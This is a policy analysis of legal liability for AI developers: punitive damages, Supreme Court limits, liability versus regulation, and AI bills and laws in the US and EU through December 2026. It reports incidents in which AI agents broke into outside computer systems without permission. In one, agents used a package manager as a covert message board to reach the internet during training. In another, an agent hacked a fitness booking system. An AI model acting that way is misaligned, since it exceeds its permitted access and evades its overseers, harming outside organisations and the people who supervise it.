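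Juries may also be biased. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors (people who judge an invented case for research), describes "blame leakage" from an AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the company that deployed it. The paper proposes that victims should be able to collect full damages from either the user or the company if both were careless. But the study was about sharing blame for a harm that had happened, so it is only weak evidence of how jurors would estimate the chance of one that hadn't.

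A fixed rule would leave juries less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson earlier suggested calculating punitive damages from a checklist of conditions that might allow an AI to kill everyone, with larger awards for systems that met more of them. Weil thinks this formula is arbitrary and that juries would still have to argue about, for example, whether a system was partly self-improving. He would welcome a better formula with terms that were easier to estimate, and says a legislature could require juries to use it.

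Wrongful death law, taken literally, would set the part of N that comes from extinction at zero. Weil's punitive damages stand in for the compensation that victims of a catastrophe could have claimed. Most states exclude the dead person's own loss from damages, and a quick, painless extinction would leave no bereaved relatives to compensate. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept this result, but he would change the statutes to be safe.

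### What the Constitution allows

Even if a jury could make a perfect estimate, American courts would probably strike down the award. The Constitution forbids states from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court uses this rule to limit punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a new car without telling him it had been repainted.

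Courts now consider how bad the conduct was, how the punitive damages compare with the actual or potential harm, and what penalties the law sets for similar conduct, as PastPaperHero's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* explains.

The Supreme Court clarified the limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case about an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim. According to Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, six of nine justices rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. Oncidi (2003), in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell*, quotes the Court as saying that "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" would satisfy due process, and that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation might be close to the limit.

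The awards in the worked example are 800 and 8,000 times the compensation. If a court allowed punitive damages of nine times the compensation, the company would pay $900 million. With a 10% chance of the incident, the expected payment would be $90 million, about 0.1% of the $80 billion risk.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court largely closed off one reply Weil could make, which is that courts compare punitive damages with potential as well as actual harm, and the potential harm from extinction is enormous. A smoker's widow had sued Philip Morris for deceiving him. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* reports that the jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Five of the nine justices sent the case back to the Oregon courts, holding that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming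 people who aren't part of the lawsuit.

The jury can still consider the danger to other people when it decides how reprehensible the company's conduct was, as Troutman's *Bad Faith* explains. Potential harm can also count toward the ratio, but only potential harm to the person suing, according to JD Supra. Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a life that regulators value at $10 million comes to $10, so a court that weighted potential harm by its probability might add only $10 to the harm side of each patient's ratio.

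Weil's main answer is to pass a statute. Under *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, due process requires that a defendant have fair notice of both the conduct the law will punish and how severe the punishment may be. A statute that announced the formula in advance would give that notice. But it might still conflict with *Philip Morris*, since the jury would still be punishing the company for a danger to strangers. Showing that larger awards would deter companies better isn't enough either. The Federalist Society notes that the Supreme Court's power over punitive damages comes from the Due Process Clause and doesn't include a general authority to make them economically efficient.

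A statute would also have to change the usual state rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness. Under that rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would normally owe no punitive damages, even if it was strictly liable for the patients' injuries. Weil thinks courts could drop this requirement but probably won't, partly because they would have to drop it for every industry, not only AI. Legislatures could drop it for AI alone, but he concedes that when they reform tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that if politicians begin to consider banning large models, making companies pay for their risks will look moderate.

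It is also unclear who should get the money. If 1,000 patients had each suffered $100,000 of harm, even the smaller award would give each of them $80 million. Weil suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. That would reduce the patients' windfall, but it wouldn't change what the court was punishing the company for.

### The 2026 intrusions as near misses

The intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 look much like the near misses Weil had in mind. AI agents entered outside organisations' computers without permission, and more capable agents might have done far more damage.

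The compensable harm was probably small. A victim could try to claim the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems, plus any lost business. If this came to $5 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $45 million. But even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would make N $80 billion, which is 16,000 times the compensable harm. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court left room for higher ratios where especially bad conduct causes little economic loss, but nowhere near 16,000 to 1.

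A smaller incident shows the mismatch more clearly. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Losing a place in a fitness class is hardly worth suing over, even if it is alarming that an agent would break into a computer system.

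Under Weil's formula, whether punitive damages for the test intrusions should be large depends on what would have prevented them. If the best precaution was to train agents not to break into computers, that training might also have made a catastrophe less likely, and EP would be high. But if an engineer could have prevented an intrusion simply by disconnecting the test from the internet, the agent would still have been just as dangerous once someone deployed it.

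Victims could struggle to win even ordinary damages. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to prove that the developer was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts could sometimes infer carelessness from the circumstances, such as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Recklessness is harder to prove, though it should be easier if a developer repeats a test it knows has gone wrong before.

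More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and they may take action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Axios also mentions a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in deaths, mental distress and other harms, but no claims or settlements by organisations whose systems the agents had entered. Some of these organisations may have settled privately, and others may have decided that a few million dollars wasn't worth a dispute with a company whose models they use.

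A private settlement would also avoid the jury that Weil relies on. Under his proposal, a victim with a $5 million loss could threaten to ask for $80 billion, so the case might settle for far more than $5 million but far less than N. The company would then pay for only part of the risk it had taken.

The developers in these cases told the public what their agents had done, and other companies could learn from it. They might have been less open if admitting to a $5 million intrusion had exposed them to an $80 billion claim. Any law that adopted Weil's formula would therefore need strong penalties for concealing an incident. Otherwise, developers could have more reason to hide near misses than to prevent them.

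## Should damages or rules made in advance carry the weight, and what have lawmakers chosen?

Punitive damages, insurance premiums and fees all influence a developer through its finances. A government can also require a safety test or forbid a release, even if the company could never pay for a disaster and nobody would survive to sue it. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out when each approach works better.

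### Shavell's four tests

Shavell compared liability with regulation on four factors. Liability is usually better if firms know more about the risk than the regulator does, and it is usually cheaper to run. Regulation is better if firms couldn't pay for the harm or would probably never face a lawsuit.

A regulator has to know which precautions to require, while a liable firm can choose its own. AI developers know more about their models than officials do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

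But developers don't always know what their own systems are doing. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports one account of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. During a training run, they turned a software package manager into a message board, shared information on it and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its agents were responsible. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told senators that detailed human supervision is often impossible because agents do so much so quickly.

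As with Trout's fee, a regulator could be quite wrong about the size of the danger and still do better than liability. In the earlier worked example with $10 trillion of harm, a strictly liable developer with $237 billion spends $54.7 million a year on care instead of the efficient $92.1 million, for a total of about $477 million in care and expected harm. If a regulator underestimated the harm tenfold and set its rule accordingly, the total would be $169 million. A regulator that overestimated the harm could require about five times the efficient spending on care before its rule cost more than liability.

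These figures depend on the regulator knowing which precautions work. A rule that required useless tests would raise the developer's costs without reducing the risk. For AI, this is a more serious objection to regulation than uncertainty about the size of the potential harm.

Regulation is better suited than liability to the largest disasters because companies could not pay the damages. Anthropic's $237 billion, for example, would cover only 2.4% of $10 trillion in damages. Regulators also impose fines, but to deter a company, a fine only has to exceed what the company expected to save by breaking the rule. That saving is usually far less than the damage a disaster would do, so the company is much more likely to be able to pay the fine.

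The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours rules made in advance. Axios notes that a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised an agent and the person who gave it a task may all share responsibility for the agent's actions. The experts on Keith's panel thought liability would be harder to establish if a user had told the agent to do wrong, if several parties had modified an open model, or if nobody had intended the harm.

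Liability usually costs less to administer than rules made in advance, because courts only get involved after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to be paid every year. This is a strong argument against inspecting every driver's habits, but a much weaker one against inspecting frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them.

Shavell recommended using both liability and regulation for many risks. He also argued that obeying regulations shouldn't automatically protect a firm from liability, because a firm with that protection would have no reason to do more than the regulations require.

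Liability can add to rules made in advance when a developer knows more about the risk than the regulator does. In the worked example, a regulator that can't tell whether a developer's model could cause $100 billion of harm or $10 trillion requires the developer to spend $46.1 million on care, the amount that suits the smaller figure. If the developer knows that the larger figure is right, has $237 billion and is strictly liable, it will spend $54.7 million. The extra $8.6 million reduces expected harm by about $580 million a year.

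### A gap-filler or the centrepiece?

In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments could regulate frontier AI properly. By Weil's account, they doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms and expected courts to adapt too slowly. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, and that some developers would irrationally keep going despite the threat of damages.

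Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it directly makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create. He added that every safety policy depends on an estimate of the risk. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how a particular system failed.

Weil's best argument is that strict liability encourages safety research. Rules can make companies adopt precautions that people already understand, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A strictly liable developer has a financial reason to look for new precautions, because each one reduces the damages it expects to pay. It lacks this reason under a negligence rule, because it owes nothing if it follows established practice. Weil says his opponents accept this point.

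Weil is less convincing about precautions that people already understand. He argues that if a rule is clearly worth its cost, developers who expect to be liable will probably follow it anyway. That would be true of a developer that expected to pay for all the harm. But the developer in the worked example doesn't buy $37.4 million of care that is clearly worth its cost, because most of the benefit goes to people it could never compensate. As a remedy, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, but American courts would probably reduce them or strike them down.

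Weil responds to the worry that courts are slow by proposing that legislatures settle the liability rules before any case arises. For developers who press on regardless, he again proposes compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get insurance would have to raise enough spare capital from its investors to cover the risk, or keep the model off the market. He admits that this is partly regulation.

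Van der Merwe and his co-authors also suggested the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model. Weil objects that the Act suited nuclear power because regulators knew how to make a power station safe. He says no set of rules for AI would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

This is a good reason not to cap liability and rely on regulations for the rest. But it is also a problem for liability, because if no known precaution is good enough, the threat of damages can only persuade a developer to wait until somebody finds one. A developer that could pay for only a fraction of the harm has too little reason to wait, though a regulator could order it to.

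Weil accepts that existing tort law fails to deter very large harms, and he would use regulation in several areas. A company may be unable to protect its models from another country's intelligence services, so he thinks governments may need to impose security rules and help defend the models. He would also consider regulating the release of open models directly. In *The limits of liability*, he suggests prizes and public subsidies for safety research that competitors could copy.

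### Ball's case against tort liability

Dean Ball thinks tort liability could badly damage the AI industry. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he points out that American law limits liability for innovations such as COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. Software companies have mostly escaped lawsuits too, partly because tort law deals mainly with physical harm and partly because customers accept contracts that disclaim responsibility.

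Ball's list doesn't show that these technologies would have failed without protection. Cars and medicines became enormous industries while their makers faced lawsuits.

Ball has a better argument about who makes the rules. Judges and legal scholars built most of America's strict liability for products in the twentieth century, and voters and legislatures had little say. He fears that courts could make the rules for AI in the same way. He also compares the present system to a casino, in which a few lucky people win large sums.

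Ball describes two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for full protection from lawsuits or a firm limit on damages. Or a standards body could publish best practices, and companies that followed them would be protected from liability. A company with a better idea could then ignore the best practices, carry insurance and defend itself in court if sued. Both proposals conflict with Shavell's advice, since a protected developer would have no legal reason to do more than the standard required.

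Ball's favourite idea is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and each business customer. In return, developers would get protection from tort claims. A reader objected that this does nothing for a stranger who never signed a contract. The reader argued that somebody has to bear the stranger's loss, and that the developer is better placed to prevent it. Ball allows for contracts that compensate third parties, but the stranger would have no part in negotiating them.

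Ball says his contracts probably wouldn't cover catastrophes. He also accepts that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. For these risks, he suggests technical standards or, once people understand the risks better, collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Ball and Weil disagree about most of tort law, but both think ordinary damages are too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

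### What lawmakers had done by December 2026

Lawmakers had enacted more AI laws that set rules in advance than laws that provide for damages. In the United States, members of Congress had proposed several ways to make it easier to sue developers, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

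| Measure | Status | Effect on damages | Action before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | None | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | None | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | None reported | Independent audits |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Bill in spring 2026 | Would shield developers from some claims | Published safety plans, as a condition of the shield |
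| AI LEAD Act | Bill in Congress | Would make it easier to sue | Registration of foreign AI providers |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft in March 2026 | Would make it easier to sue | A duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill in Congress | Would make it easier to sue over hacking | Lawsuits by attorneys general to block offenders |
| CLAIM Act | Draft bill | Would make it easier to sue | None reported |
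| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress, under revision | None reported | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Proposal to lawmakers, under revision | None reported | Outside evaluations and court orders |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Makes it easier to sue and ends an optional cap | None |
| EU AI Act | Law, with some duties still to come | None | Risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models |

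### Illinois and the liability shield

SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for some of the worst disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish detailed safety and transparency plans, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

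OpenAI supported the bill and said it wanted a consistent safety framework across the states. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed another, SB 3261, which would require independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents.

The liability shield would cost each victim of a $10 trillion disaster little, because they could never collect more than a few cents on the dollar anyway. It would cost victims of a $5 billion disaster much more, because OpenAI or Anthropic could probably pay them in full without it. In both cases, a developer that was merely careless would have less reason to become more careful.

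The $1 billion threshold could also discourage precautions that make an accident less severe. Suppose a careless developer has published its plans, and its system is about to cause $1.2 billion of property damage. The developer would owe nothing for that damage, but if an emergency shutdown reduced it to $800 million, the developer would lose the shield and owe the full $800 million. A court might call it reckless to leave out the shutdown on purpose, but it would be hard to prove the omission was deliberate if the developer had never built one.

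The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability at about the same level of harm at which SB 3444 would remove liability for negligence.

SB 3444 needed a vote in the full Illinois Senate by 15 May 2026. That July, the state's governor signed SB 315, which requires audits. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gave SB 315 as its Illinois example of a state frontier AI law that a federal law might override.

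An audit can find a problem before anyone is hurt. If auditors warned a developer about a fault in its model and the developer released it anyway, victims could later use the warning as evidence of negligence or recklessness.

### Are the fines large enough?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state can collect these fines, and victims get no new right to sue for damages.

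The fines avoid the judgment-proof problem because every frontier developer can easily pay them. The trouble is that breaking the rules may be cheaper than obeying them. To deter a violation, a fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed what the company saves:

fine × chance of getting caught > saving

In the worked example, the developer with $237 billion spends $54.7 million a year on care instead of $92.1 million, which saves it about $28 million after the extra damages it would expect to pay. If inspectors caught it half the time, a fine would have to exceed about $55 million to deter this. California would need to find 55 separate violations to fine the company that much.

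The comparison is a little unfair to California, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing and keep to their published plans, which may be cheap. It doesn't set how much they must spend on safety. A developer publicly found to have lied about its tests could also lose customers. But a fine of $1 million gives a company with billions in revenue almost no extra reason to delay a model that is ready for release.

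The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and those that fail may owe up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. On the figures above, that would be more than enough, if regulators were willing to impose it and could tell when a developer had done too little. Axios reports that the EU has begun enforcing the Act, although its main rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

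### Proposals in Congress to make suing easier

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. A parent could then sue the developer of an AI system that hurt their child, just as they could sue the maker of a faulty toy car, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*.

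The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would also require foreign AI providers to register, according to its contents list. Registration could make a foreign company easier to sue, but it wouldn't move any of the company's money to the United States.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers could face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims wouldn't have to show that a better one existed. This could help people harmed by advanced AI, because the hardest part of their case may be naming a precaution that would have worked.

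Blackburn's draft would also make developers and deployers (businesses that use AI systems) jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. This would help most if a small developer had sold its model to a large bank. It would do little after a disaster that cost more than the two companies' combined assets. Blackburn hadn't formally introduced the draft by late March.

Her draft would stop companies from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't normally stop a stranger from suing the provider, but it may let the provider pass the cost to a customer with much less money.

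After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, senators concentrated on hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that, at a hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley predicted developers would take more care over how they trained their agents if they expected to be liable for what the agents did. Shavell's model supports his prediction as long as the developers could pay for the harm. Hawley's examples were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank, and the largest developers could pay for the damage in most such cases.

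The next day, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack computers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable. Murphy wants executives to face prison.

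The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop a developer that had committed or attempted a hacking offence. This power could prevent harm, but only if someone noticed the attempt.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Ball's reader thought contracts would leave these third parties out.

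None of these proposals had become law by December. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses will meet in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act among the bills that could shape the new Congress's agenda. But the president has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI, and he can veto what Congress passes.

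### Proposals in Congress to stop dangerous models

Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain.

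That October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would also require outside evaluations, but would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

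Requiring proof of imminent danger brings back a weakness of lawsuits, because under Anthropic's draft, uncertainty about whether a model is safe would help the developer. A government acting in advance should be able to stop a model because nobody knows whether it is safe. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The lawyer Nathan Calvin complains that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

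There is a reasonable case for involving a court. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company in that position might fear that officials would use an emergency power to punish it for political reasons. A judge could guard against this without making the government prove that disaster was imminent, for example by reviewing an order soon after it took effect.

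The draft also sets weak rules for evaluators. Developers could choose and pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. An evaluator that overlooks a danger might lose only its reputation, whereas an insurer may have to pay for the disaster. Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, according to CNA.

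Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Trahan is also revising the FRONTIER Act, which in its original version would stop states from imposing their own new rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the changes she outlined on 19 November would let states keep rules that were more protective than the federal ones. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them.

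Federal limits on state law also matter for damages, because most American tort law comes from the states. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act explicitly kept state laws of general application. That would normally include ordinary negligence law, but it might not include a state law written specifically to make frontier developers strictly liable.

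Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter rule. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency was in place. Unlike damages, a ban could work against a danger that would leave nobody to sue. But developers in other countries could continue, because an American law would fall short of the global ban that Weil had in mind.

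### Europe makes suing easier

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have helped people sue for negligence, but it wouldn't have given companies more money to pay damages. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system to do harm.

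The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect causes harm, even if it was careful. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

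The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new one removes this option. The change could be worth a lot to victims of a mass-market AI system, because one fault might injure thousands of people.

If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the directive also lets victims sue someone inside it, such as an importer. This would help with the problem India had collecting from Union Carbide, though an importer may own much less than the manufacturer.

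Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so victims have no manufacturer to sue under it, however much harm the software does.

### Does any law make developers hold the money?

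SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive don't require AI developers to hold funds or insurance against a catastrophe. Nothing reported about SB 315 or the federal proposals suggests that they do either. By contrast, a nuclear operator must have $500 million of liability cover to run a large American reactor.

The new directive comes closest to dealing with insolvency. If victims can't collect because the liable company has gone bankrupt or no longer exists, EU countries may set up a scheme to compensate them, preferably without using public money. The directive doesn't oblige any country to do this or to collect contributions from developers beforehand.

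Compulsory insurance is still only a proposal. In October 2026, the experts on Keith's panel discussed a version based on the Price-Anderson Act. Until a legislature adopts something like it, laws that make developers easier to sue will increase what they owe after a catastrophe without increasing their ability to pay.
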